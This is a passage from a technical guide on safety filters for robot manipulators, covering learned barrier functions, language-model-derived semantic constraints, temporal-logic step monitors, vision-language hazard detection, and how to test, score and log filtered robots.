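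A filter based on the learned barrier was tested on a Franka arm that throws a tomato into a bin with a dustpan. When the camera images were ten steps old, the filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing one. These tests replayed recorded commands, so they don't show whether a policy could have finished the task after a correction.

The guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest. It limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, not how often the robot fails. With the hardware settings, the limit is 62% of the steps in a 100-step run, and it holds with a probability of only 75%. Cao and Bansal state that their method offers no formal safety guarantee.

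Calibration also covers only labelled failures. A filter trained on spills may not stop the robot from tearing the bag. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user add a failure at run time by supplying an image of it, but the world model must still be able to predict how the robot would reach that failure.

Automatic labelling is not yet reliable enough to replace people. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) asked eleven vision-language models whether the robot had disturbed an object it was supposed to avoid. The most accurate model overall recognized 95.2% of the safe images but only 56.4% of the failures. A margin trained on its labels would classify many failures as safe, and calibrating the filter with the same labels wouldn't reveal the error.

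## Hazards that depend on what things are and what an action means

A robot can carry a cup of water over a laptop without hitting anything or exceeding any force limit, but one drip may ruin the laptop. This is a semantic hazard, a danger that depends on what objects are or what an action means, not only on positions and speeds. Engineers can translate some semantic hazards into constraints that a CBF-QP enforces. Others don't show up in the robot's motion, so a filter on that motion can't detect them.

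### Turning object labels into constraints

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built such a translation for a Franka arm. Before the arm moves, their system makes a 3D map of the scene from 50 to 200 colour and depth images and labels each object. A language model, GPT-4o, then receives a description of the scene, the name of the object in the gripper and the name of one object nearby. Its answers become three kinds of constraint:

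- Forbidden spatial relations. A cup of water must not be above a laptop, and a lit candle must not be below a balloon. The system has 12 relations to choose from.
- Caution. The arm must approach certain objects more slowly than others.
- Limited rotation. The gripper has to keep a full cup upright but may turn a dry sponge freely.

To express "above the laptop", the software copies the laptop's points, moves the copy up beyond the arm's reach and fits a smooth column around both sets. The shape is a superquadric, which can range from an ellipsoid to a box with rounded corners:

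$$g = \left(\left|\frac{x}{a_x}\right|^{2/\epsilon_2} + \left|\frac{y}{a_y}\right|^{2/\epsilon_2}\right)^{\epsilon_2/\epsilon_1} + \left|\frac{z}{a_z}\right|^{2/\epsilon_1}, \qquad h = g - 1$$

Here $x$, $y$ and $z$ give the gripper's position relative to the centre of the column, the three $a$ values set the column's size, and the two $\epsilon$ values set how square it is. $h$ is positive outside the column, so the ordinary barrier condition keeps the gripper out.

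Suppose the column extends 20 cm from its centre along the laptop and 15 cm across it. With both $\epsilon$ values at 0.5, every term is a fourth power. At mid-height, a point 16 cm along and 12 cm across gives $g = 0.8^4 + 0.8^4 = 0.82$, so it lies inside the column. With both values at 1, the shape is an ellipsoid and the same point gives 1.28. The point is then outside, so the cup could pass over that corner of the laptop.

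Caution reduces how fast $h$ may fall. In one demonstration, Brunke and colleagues used $\alpha(h) = h^2$ for normal motion and a quarter of that for cautious motion. For the column above, a gripper 5 cm from the end of the laptop could approach it at up to 5.3 cm/s normally and 1.3 cm/s with caution.

The limit on rotation is not guaranteed to hold, because it is a penalty in the cost function rather than a constraint. Using a penalty makes the quadratic program more likely to have a solution. With the penalty on, the arm's median rotation speed was 75% lower when it held a cup of water than when it held a dry sponge.

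Even a hard limit on tilt wouldn't prevent every spill. A cup with a radius of 4 cm spills at a tilt of about 27 degrees if the water is 2 cm below the rim, but at 7 degrees if the water is 0.5 cm below it. The fuller cup also spills while upright if the arm accelerates it sideways at 2 m/s², which tilts the water's surface by more than 11 degrees. The right limits on tilt and acceleration depend on how full the cup is, and a camera may not be able to see that.

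### Results on a real arm

In the main test, a person steered the arm by remote control through three scenes while it held different objects. Brunke and colleagues tested their filter, no filter, and a geometric filter that prevented collisions but had no semantic constraints. The table gives the average share of time steps in which the arm violated any constraint, with five runs per cell.

| Objects in the scene | Object in the gripper | No filter | Geometric filter | Semantic filter |
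|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Cup of water | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | Cup of water | 59% | 42% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | Lit candle | 65% | 51% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Lit candle | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Knife | 49% | 31% | 0% |

In three other combinations, such as a dry sponge among books, the geometric filter was enough to remove all violations.

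The zeros show that the filter enforced the constraints it had, but not that the language model had found every hazard, because a hazard missing from the list can't count as a violation. A separate test used more than 50 constraints with known correct answers. When GPT-4o was asked to list all constraints at once, it found 78% of them, and only 29% of its proposals were correct. When it was asked about one pair of objects and one relation at a time, it found 99%, and 60% of its proposals were correct. The team had adjusted the prompt until it was accurate enough on validation data, so results in an unfamiliar kitchen could be worse. The 40% of proposals that were wrong may also keep the robot out of space it could have used safely.

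Brunke and colleagues also applied the filter to diffusion policies in a real kitchen, where it stopped the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurized spray can on a stove. The robot should fail these tasks, so a low success rate would be a good result.

### Filters that accept rules in words

The idea has since spread to other robots and to VLA models. *Graph-Fused Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gu, Cheng and Gao, 2026) combines it with a VLA model that controls two arms and assigns tasks to each. A language model identifies unsafe spatial relations and poses, and a CBF enforces constraints against them, along with collision limits. *From Words to Safety* (2025) translates spoken-style instructions into structured safety rules and enforces them while a mobile robot navigates.

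Those systems translate words into geometry. Tabbara and colleagues instead train a single filter that receives the safety rule as text, along with the camera images, and estimates whether an action will break the rule. The filter reuses the part of π0.5 that processes images and language. In tests on pick-and-place, table wiping and block stacking, it reduced violations and transferred partly to rules it hadn't trained on. They also found that adding a safety rule to the policy's own instruction can have little effect on what the policy does, so it isn't a reliable substitute for the filter.

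All of these systems depend on a model that recognizes danger. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, measured this ability separately from motion. Four of their benchmark's five parts test physical safety, such as avoiding a person's hand. In the fifth, semantic part, a model receives a still image and an instruction and has to decide whether the action is safe, with no robot motion or filter involved. The table shows how often two models designed for robots refused dangerous instructions in this test.

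| Type of instruction | RoboBrain2.0 | RynnBrain |
|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious | 80% | 56% |
| Physically hazardous | 40% | 72% |
| Subtly dangerous | 20% | 36% |

Both models accepted most of the subtly dangerous instructions. The refusal rate leaves out harmless instructions, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. Each figure comes from only five tasks, with ten trials per task. RoboBrain2.0 has 7 billion parameters, and much larger general-purpose models might do better.

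### A test for whether a filter can express a hazard

A low-level filter receives the robot's state, sensor readings and each motion command. It can prevent a hazard if four conditions hold:

1. The robot can estimate everything the hazard depends on.
2. A designer can draw a boundary that the robot reaches before any harm occurs.
3. Some available command keeps the robot inside the boundary.
4. The system has the constraint before the robot needs it.

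Water above a laptop meets all four. Other household hazards fail for different reasons:

| Hazard | Can the robot estimate it? | Is there a boundary before harm? | Can a command prevent it? | Is the constraint known in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water above a laptop | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if mapped first |
| Unlabelled bottle of bleach | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Knife handed to a child | Usually | Roughly | Usually | Only if the system recognizes the child early |
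| Stove left on | Yes, with a suitable sensor | Yes | Not by correcting motion alone | Yes |
| Safe steps in a dangerous order | Yes, with a record of past steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful purpose | No | No | Only by refusing the task | No |

A robot might have to empty an unlabelled bottle into a bucket that already contains an acidic cleaner. If the bottle holds bleach, the mixture gives off chlorine gas. A rule against tilting the bottle over the bucket is simple and easy for the robot to obey, but nothing in the image identifies the liquid.

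*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) turns written laboratory rules into monitors that check a robot's commands. For a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, the monitor blocks the robot from pouring either one into a container that already holds the other. Such a filter needs a record of what every container holds, which the paper's simulated laboratory provides. Without that record, a household robot could refuse to pour any liquid it can't identify, but that would also stop it from pouring water from a plain jug.

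The danger of a knife depends partly on geometry. For *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of tasks that need nearly the same motion but differ in danger, such as handing a baby a toy or a knife. They trained the policy π0 on only the safe tasks and ran it on a real Franka arm, with a soft mannequin in place of the baby. It completed 89% of the safe handovers and 82% of the dangerous ones.

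A safety filter could use a barrier to keep a gripper holding a knife at least a metre from any child the camera detects. If the child walks toward the robot, the arm has to retreat, but it can do so only as far as its reach allows. The rule is also crude, because it could stop a teenager who is learning to cook from taking the knife with a parent's permission. The robot can't measure permission as a distance.

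Leaving a stove on is harm by omission. Suppose an empty pan on a lit burner becomes dangerous after ten minutes, and the robot needs one minute to return and turn off the burner. A designer could set $h$ to the time left before danger minus the time the robot needs to do this. $h$ falls while the robot is away and reaches zero after nine minutes if the robot stays one minute away.

At that point, a CBF-QP could steer the robot back toward the stove, but it couldn't turn the knob. That takes a sequence of reaching, gripping and twisting, so the filter would need a backup controller with this skill. The filter of Brunke and colleagues has a more basic limitation. It only corrects commands it receives, so it can't act if the policy has finished cooking and stopped sending them.

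### When safe and harmful motions look the same

A filter's output depends only on its inputs. If two situations produce the same robot state, sensor readings and command, the filter must permit both or block both, even if only one is harmful.

A low-level filter can handle some of these hazards if it receives more than distance measurements. Temperature readings, object labels or a record of past steps can let it represent an overheated pan or a knife that has just cut raw chicken, which a purely geometric barrier can't express.

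Purpose and consent aren't properties of the robot's motion or of the objects around it. A robot that takes a phone from a bedside table moves the same way whether the owner or someone else asked for it. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) found that π0.5 completed ordinary simulated kitchen tasks in 95% to 97% of runs, whatever purpose the instruction stated. Before the robot starts, something other than the motion filter has to check who gave the instruction and why.

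Tests of *PaCo-VLA*, the system that filters stiffness and damping, show how a safety score can miss what an action means. In 144 simulated trials, the instruction named the wrong object. The robot stayed within its force, torque and damping limits in every trial, for a safety rate of 100%, but never completed the intended task. With the correct instruction and live images, it succeeded in 141 of 144 trials, also with a safety rate of 100%.

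The wrong objects in these trials weren't dangerous, and the team designed the test to find out whether the robot's success depended on language and vision. The result still matters for safety because a robot could satisfy the same limits while gently inserting a plug into the wrong machine or giving a patient somebody else's medicine. Cui and colleagues saw a similar problem in the physical part of LIBERO-Safety, where policies made stable, collision-free grasps of the wrong object when several objects looked alike.

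### Checking the order of steps

If a robot uses the same knife for salad and raw chicken, it can safely cut the salad first, but if it cuts the chicken first, it has to wash the knife before cutting the salad. Every cut may be within all distance and force limits, and a camera can't see the contamination, so the safety filter has to keep track of what the knife has touched since it was last washed.

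Linear temporal logic can express the rule:

$$\mathbf{G}\left(\text{chicken} \rightarrow (\neg\,\text{salad}\;\mathbf{W}\;\text{wash})\right)$$

$\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step", $\neg$ means "not", and $\mathbf{W}$ means "unless and until". In words, once the knife has cut chicken, it may not cut salad until someone has washed the knife. Software can turn this into a monitor with two states, clean and contaminated. Cutting chicken changes the state to contaminated, washing changes it back, and a shield blocks cutting salad while the knife is contaminated.

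This is a far smaller problem than building a discrete shield for the arm's joints. Ten such rules with two states each have at most 1,024 combinations. The monitor can also switch on a geometric barrier, such as a keep-out region around the salad after the knife has cut chicken. It has to do this before the knife reaches the salad, or $h$ will already be negative when the barrier starts.

Detecting the steps is the difficult part. A VLA policy may output 20 small displacements a second without identifying any of them as "cut chicken". If a planner gives the policy one named subtask at a time, the system can check the rule at each subtask. Otherwise, a perception model has to recognize each event from images, and if it misses the chicken, the rule never takes effect.

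Several systems check rules at this level. LabGuard monitors the sequence of laboratory steps. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) writes safety rules in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic that also handles measured quantities such as force, but it scores recorded runs and doesn't block actions. Tabbara and colleagues describe other researchers' work on reachability filters for temporal-logic rules. These filters switch from one learned value to another as the task progresses.

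*A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a whole plan before the robot moves. A small model selects the rules that apply to the task and scene from a library of written safety rules. A planner uses these rules to produce a list of actions, and a vision-language model inspects the list. If the vision-language model rejects the plan, it also corrects the set of rules, and the planner tries again. After three failed inspections, the robot calls a person. Because the vision-language model is learned, its approval doesn't prove that the plan is safe.

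*Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (Hong, Wei and Zhang, 2026) restricts what the language model may request. The model can call only a small set of tools, such as "pick" or "pour", and software checks that each call names an object in the scene and stays within set limits. If the instruction mentions "the cup" and there are two cups, the system asks which one. Pouring tasks must follow a fixed order of picking, moving, pouring and placing. A motion planner checks the whole movement for collisions before the arm starts.

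On a real arm, this system succeeded in up to 80% of the ten trials for each pouring task. The checks cover whether the arm can carry out the motion safely, but they don't predict how the material will flow and wouldn't identify an unlabelled bottle of bleach.

Plan checks can also catch some omissions. A rule such as "after turning on the stove, eventually turn it off" can't be enforced by blocking individual actions, because at every moment the robot could still turn the stove off later. Instead, a plan checker can reject any plan that ends with the stove on, or a designer can add a deadline, such as ten minutes, after which leaving the stove on breaks the rule. The plan checker doesn't help if the robot drops the pan and abandons the plan before turning off the stove.

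### Can vision-language models supply the missing constraints?

A good vision-language model could fill many of these gaps. It can read a bottle's label, recognize a child, compare a plan with safety advice and flag a suspicious instruction. It can do this even for objects that no engineer thought of. The low-level filter would then only have to enforce the constraints that the model supplies. GPT-4o found 99% of the constraints in tests by Brunke and colleagues, and newer models may do better.

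Chen and colleagues tested a simpler version in which a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, could stop the policy but not correct its motion. Given both the instruction and the image, the model detected every electrical, fire and privacy hazard.

| Type of hazard | Dangerous tasks detected | Safe tasks wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 100% | 5% |
| Fire | 100% | 33% |
| Privacy | 100% | 0% |
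| Harm to people | 93% | 22% |
| Food | 75% | 0% |
| Chemical | 73% | 13% |
| Property | 0% | 0% |

The model detected none of the property hazards, such as throwing away a wallet or ring. Whether throwing something away is harmful depends on what the owner wants, which the image and instruction may not show. The model missed about a quarter of the dangerous tasks involving chemicals. Given only the image, it detected 24% of all hazards, so most of its success depended on the wording of the instruction.

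Small error rates can add up. If a kitchen has 20 semantic hazards and the model has a 99% chance of finding each one, the chance that it misses at least one is about 18%, assuming the errors are independent. Real errors are often not independent. For example, the 6 wrong obstacle names in Agarwal's 624 episodes were all the same phrase. In a semantic filter, a wrong label can also produce the wrong rules. Brunke and colleagues choose each label from a fixed list of categories, so an object that isn't on the list gets the name of something else. If the system labels a tablet computer as a tray, it may allow a cup of water above it.

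Translating written rules into exact conditions is another source of error. LabGuard's trained model reproduced the correct condition exactly for only 23.1% of rules from sources it hadn't trained on, though many of its other translations may still have been close enough to work. Unsafe events fell to 23.8% with monitors from the trained model, compared with 39.5% with monitors from the same language model without the training. Even 23.8% is much too high for a laboratory that handles toxic chemicals.

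An alternative is to teach the policy itself to refuse. Chen and colleagues added training examples in which the robot approaches the scene of a dangerous task and then returns to its starting position. On the real arm, the policy's completion rate for dangerous tasks fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, while its success rate on safe tasks barely changed, from 46.0% to 47.4%. In simulation, however, the remaining failures were concentrated in pairs of tasks that look alike, including the handover to a baby. The policy may have learned to recognize particular objects and phrases instead of the danger itself.

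Delay limits how a filter can use a model's answers. In the 1.15 seconds that Agarwal's system needed to identify a hazard, an arm moving at 0.30 m/s covers 34 cm. This delay is acceptable for a laptop that stays on a table, because the model can supply the constraint before the arm moves and a fast filter can enforce it from then on.

Waiting for the slow model to decide whether someone is a child doesn't work when a child walks in while the robot is holding a knife. At 1 m/s, the child covers more than a metre before the answer arrives. A safer design would have a fast detector treat every new arrival as a child until the slow model has answered, so the arm starts moving the knife away at once. But this would also interrupt the robot whenever an adult entered the kitchen.

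## Testing a filtered robot and reading the results

Before testing a safety filter, the tester should write down what the filter is meant to prevent and what it assumes. In the example of the dish beside the glass, the filter might have to keep the gripper and wrist from touching a single stationary glass on the table. It might assume that the estimated position of the glass is at most 2 cm off and at most a quarter of a second old. If the forearm knocks the glass over, the filter has still met its specification, but the specification was too narrow. If the gripper hits the glass while every assumption holds, the software or the proof contains an error.

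The tester then runs the same episodes with and without the filter, reports both safety and task completion, and violates the filter's assumptions one at a time.

### Running matched episodes

In simulation, the runs with and without the filter can start from the same layout and use the same random numbers for the policy's noise. Bolla did this for 200 pairs of episodes on long tasks. The filter made 50 unsafe episodes safe and 3 safe ones unsafe. The net gain of 23.5 percentage points doesn't show the 3 episodes that became unsafe, which are worth replaying first.

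Comparing a filtered run with an unfiltered one can mislead if the runs are not matched. *SafeVLA-Bench* reports that unfiltered π0.5 was safe in 75.5% of episodes in one evaluation and 85.0% in another, each with 200 episodes on the same group of tasks. Different starting positions or policy settings may explain the gap. If the second run had used a filter, the filter would have seemed to prevent about four in ten violations.

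Nobody can repeat an episode exactly on a physical robot. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a protocol with 50 hardware attempts and 200 simulated attempts for each task and condition, with policies run in random order and evaluated blind. To test a filter this way, one person can switch it on and off at random while another scores the videos without knowing which setting was in use.

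### What counts as a collision

SafeLIBERO counts an episode as a collision if the hazard's displacements along the three axes ever add up to more than 1 mm. In the tests with moving hazards, Agarwal subtracted the hazard's planned motion and also recorded direct contact between the robot and the hazard. The two criteria give quite different results for the same episodes:

| Criterion | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, five-ellipsoid filter | Relative reduction |
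|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard moved more than 1 mm | 65.62% | 27.27% | 58% |
| Robot touched the hazard | 53.85% | 13.17% | 76% |

The simulator recorded contact in 82% of the unfiltered collisions but only 48% of the filtered ones. In the rest, something else must have disturbed the hazard, such as an object the robot pushed into it.

Neither criterion suits every hazard. Counting only robot contact would miss a carried dish that knocks over a glass, and counting only displacement would miss a gripper that touches a hot pan without moving it.

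The severity of collisions matters too. In episodes with a collision on the static benchmark, the median displacement was 147.7 mm without a filter and 32.5 mm with five ellipsoids around the arm. When Agarwal raised the threshold from 1 mm to 10 mm, the advantage of covering the wrist and forearm fell only from 6.12 to 5.12 points, so that advantage doesn't depend on tiny nudges.

Other papers define collisions differently. *Your Model Already Knows* counts contact with any obstacle other than the target, while Bolla counts any object that moves more than 5 mm, except the target and the task's receptacle. A reader can't compare collision rates across these papers without rescoring the episodes.

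The measurement also has to be independent of the filter. If a tester scores safety with the filter's own $h$, a badly placed ellipsoid will make a collision look like a safe episode.

### Safe failures

Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-VLA*, sort episodes into four outcomes, according to whether the robot finished the task and whether it broke a safety rule. Agarwal's results for 1,600 episodes with static hazards break down as follows:

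| Outcome | No filter | Five ellipsoids, fixed hazard estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 15.06% | 52.88% |
| Unsafe success | 44.94% | 8.75% |
| Safe failure | 1.50% | 21.94% |
| Unsafe failure | 38.50% | 16.44% |

Task success hardly changed, at 60.0% without the filter and 61.6% with it, while collisions fell by 58 points. In more than a fifth of filtered episodes, the robot neither touched the hazard nor finished the task, which those two figures alone don't show. The total number of failures was about the same, so the filter seems mainly to have made failures safer.

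A robot can also score well on safety by giving up on its task. In one navigation episode that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the original policy failed with a safety cost of 23, and VICS-G reached the goal with a cost of 11. A method that considered only immediate risk had the lowest cost, 3, but it ended the episode early without reaching the goal. Nguyen and colleagues therefore report cost, completion and episode length together.

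Safe success combines safety and task success in one number, but it can hide a trade-off between them. In Bolla's long tasks, safe success rose from 62.0% to 81.5% with the filter, although task success fell by 5 points.

### What success rates hide

*SafeVLA-Bench* measures how often policies that finish their tasks do so unsafely. It scores recorded simulator runs against eight kinds of rule, which cover contact forces, disturbed objects, tilting or slipping of a held object, joint torque and contact between parts of the arm. Each rule applies only to tasks where it makes sense, so a policy may tilt a bottle when the task is to put it in a wine rack.

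The benchmark covers 24 policies, all without a safety filter. On LIBERO, 15 policies finished more than 90% of their tasks, yet they broke at least one rule in 18% to 28% of their episodes. On RoboCasa-365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of the successful episodes were unsafe. In a small test on a physical SO-101 arm, 4 of the 26 successful episodes were unsafe.

Policies that succeeded more often were not reliably safer. Among five policies tested on the same kitchen episodes, success rates ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, but the share of safe episodes stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%. Lyu and colleagues found that stronger policies were also safer, but their main comparison covers only four policies on different tasks.

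The kind of violation determines which filter could help. On LIBERO's Spatial tasks, π0.5 displaced a bystander object in 23.5% of episodes and exceeded the force limit in 1%. On the Goal tasks, those rates were 9.5% and 23.5%. A keep-out filter might prevent many of the Spatial violations, but preventing most of the Goal violations would require a limit on force.

The absolute rates depend heavily on the thresholds. With the usual force limit of 200 newtons, 49.1% of the kitchen episodes were safe on average. A limit of 100 N lowered this to 26.3%, and a limit of 500 N raised it to 76.8%. The benchmark also scores severity from 0 to 1. For force, the score rises from 0 at 200 N to 1 at 400 N, so contacts of 201 N and 500 N, which a simple count of violations would treat alike, score 0.005 and 1.

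A filtered robot may sometimes fail because the task can't be completed without breaking a safety rule. When policies moved an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful episode of every policy broke a rule. Before blaming the filter, a tester should check that someone can complete the task within the limits.

### How many clean episodes are enough?

In the main tests by Huang and colleagues, no filtered policy hit the obstacle in any set of 20 attempts. Their table gives the safety rate as 1.00 ± 0.00. The 0.00 is the standard deviation of the 20 results, which is zero when the results are identical, so it doesn't measure how uncertain the true rate is.

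If the true collision rate is $p$ and the episodes are independent, the chance of $n$ clean episodes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 20 clean episodes the limit is 13.9%, as *Physical AI* (2026) also calculates. A filter that lets the robot hit something in one episode out of seven would still have about a 5% chance of passing such a test. The table shows how many episodes stricter limits require.

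| Upper limit on the collision rate, 95% confidence | Episodes needed with no collision | Episodes needed with one collision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

A 1% limit is still weak for a household robot. If the robot did 50 tasks a day and hit something in 1% of them, it would collide every other day on average. The number of clean episodes needed also depends on the confidence level. *CORE-RL* (2026) needs only about 45 for a 5% limit because it uses 90% confidence.

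With the filter on, the twelve combinations of policy, task and training data in Huang and colleagues' main comparison produced 240 clean episodes in total, which lowers the limit to 1.2%. That limit applies only to the average over the twelve combinations and assumes the episodes are independent. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials can share a set-up or an operator, which makes their errors similar. Agarwal allows for this by averaging the results within each scene and treating the 32 scene averages as the samples, instead of the 1,600 episodes.

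A collision-free episode is also weak evidence that the filter works if the robot would not have hit anything without it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm when it reports none. Without the filter, Huang and colleagues' policies trained on direct demonstrations always hit the obstacle, so every filtered episode with those policies tested the filter. If an unfiltered policy collides in only one episode in ten, only about 30 of 300 collision-free filtered episodes tested the filter.

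Showing that a filter helps takes far fewer trials than showing that it is safe. Agarwal's physical arm made 3 contacts in 16 episodes with the filter and 11 in 16 without it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time, but the 95% confidence interval for the contact rate with the filter runs from 4% to 46%. *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 episodes per task to detect differences of less than 10 percentage points between policies.

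### Breaking the assumptions

A filtered robot may run for many episodes without a safety violation only because its cameras are accurate and its computers are fast. A tester can check this by repeating the same episodes with one fault introduced at a time.

Agarwal's filter kept 72.6% of its benefit when the ellipsoid was 50 mm away from a still hazard, but only 27.6% when the hazard moved 50 mm away from a fixed ellipsoid. A tester should run both tests, because position errors of the same size gave different results.

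The test should also include the large errors that occur with real cameras. Bolla used a network that estimated the positions of non-target objects with a median error of 0.56 mm, but one in ten errors exceeded 3.4 mm. With these estimates, the filter kept 6.5 points less of its safety gain than it did with artificial random errors of a similar median. At 25% of decisions, the network's errors made a rule look already broken, and the filter ignored that rule because it reacts only to new violations.

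The tester can delay the hazard's position data by 50, 100 or 250 milliseconds and check whether collisions increase. The hazard's speed should match the intended use.

A robot should also be tested again with the filter on after its policy is sped up. In trials where the hazard moved 300 mm and stopped, Agarwal shortened the policy's computation and found no significant change in task success without the filter, but a drop of 4.17 points with it.

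Agarwal's tests contained too few wrong labels to measure their consequences. A tester can instead give the filter the wrong object in every episode. The resulting collision rate shows how often a wrong label leads to a collision, and the ordinary tests show how often labels are wrong. The tester should also report the results for each object separately.

The tester can make the filter's optimization problem infeasible by moving the estimated positions of two hazards until both keep-out regions cover the hand and require it to move in opposite directions. The robot should then carry out its planned fallback, both with an empty gripper and while holding a full cup.

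On LIBERO's Spatial tasks, when the policy's first action chunk was unsafe, Bolla found no safe alternative among 64 samples in 43% of decisions. In a set of 106 decisions where all 16 samples had been unsafe, drawing new samples helped in only 6%, while holding the arm still before drawing them helped in 66%.

### What to log

To explain a collision or a stall, an engineer needs a record of every control step. It should contain at least:

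- the nominal command
- the executed command
- the value of $h$ for each constraint
- the solver's status, such as "solved" or "no solution"
- the age of the hazard estimate, counted from when the camera took the image

Suppose the policy keeps moving the hand toward a glass at 0.10 m/s, the gain is 2 per second, and the filter runs at 20 Hz. Part of the log might look like this, with the smallest $h$ at each time:

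| Time | h | Nominal speed | Executed speed | Solver | Age of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 8.0 cm | 0.10 m/s | 0.10 m/s | Solved | 0.05 s |
| 3.3 s | 0.6 cm | 0.10 m/s | 0.01 m/s | Solved | 0.05 s |
| 4.3 s | 0.1 cm | 0.10 m/s | 0.00 m/s | Solved | 1.05 s |
| 5.0 s | −1.0 cm | 0.10 m/s | 0.00 m/s | No solution | 0.05 s |

The last column shows that at 4.3 seconds the filter has had no new image for a second, though this otherwise looks like an ordinary head-on stall. The next image places the glass 1 cm closer. The hand should back away, but a second glass is behind the hand, so the program has no solution and the robot stops. An engineer who couldn't see the age of the estimate might blame the solver instead of the camera.

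Frequent corrections don't necessarily indicate a fault. Agarwal's filter changed about a quarter of all commands in every configuration. A long run of corrections in the same direction is more worrying, because it suggests the policy keeps steering into the keep-out region. The region may be too large, or the filter may have misclassified the target as a hazard.

**Long periods with $h$ near zero** can mean that the robot has stalled or is working carefully close to an object, so the engineer has to compare them with the robot's progress. Lyu and colleagues define a warning band just above each safety limit and count the steps a robot spends in the band or past the limit. In one episode, the robot lifted a pot successfully but spent 62% of the steps in at least one warning band or past a limit. A count of violations would have included only a brief crossing of one limit.

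For **infeasible steps**, testers should record the fallback and what happened next. They should keep episodes with such steps in the results, as Agarwal does with episodes in which the filter was inactive. Leaving them out would hide cases where the filter failed to protect the robot.

A physical robot should log force more often than distance, at the controller's rate, because force violations can be brief. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, a typical one on LIBERO lasted only one control step, or 50 milliseconds.

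### Finding where the motion changed

The filter began to change the motion at the first step where the executed command differs from the nominal one. The values of $h$ at that step usually show which hazard caused the change. After that step, adding up the differences between the two commands doesn't give the robot's distance from its original path, because each new nominal command already responds to the robot's changed position.

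If a person approved a planned path before the robot moved, the log should also include that path and the arm's measured position at every step. The distance between them shows where the robot left the approved path, including departures that the filter didn't cause. For example, a new action chunk from the policy can change the path, and a compliant controller can let the arm drift even when the nominal and executed commands match.

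Suppose somebody approves a path to the right of a glass, and the filter pushes the arm 8 cm farther right, over a laptop. Every correction may satisfy the constraint for the glass, but the person never approved moving over the laptop. A designer could set a limit of, say, 3 cm on deviation from the approved path, beyond which the robot stops in a safe pose and requests approval again.
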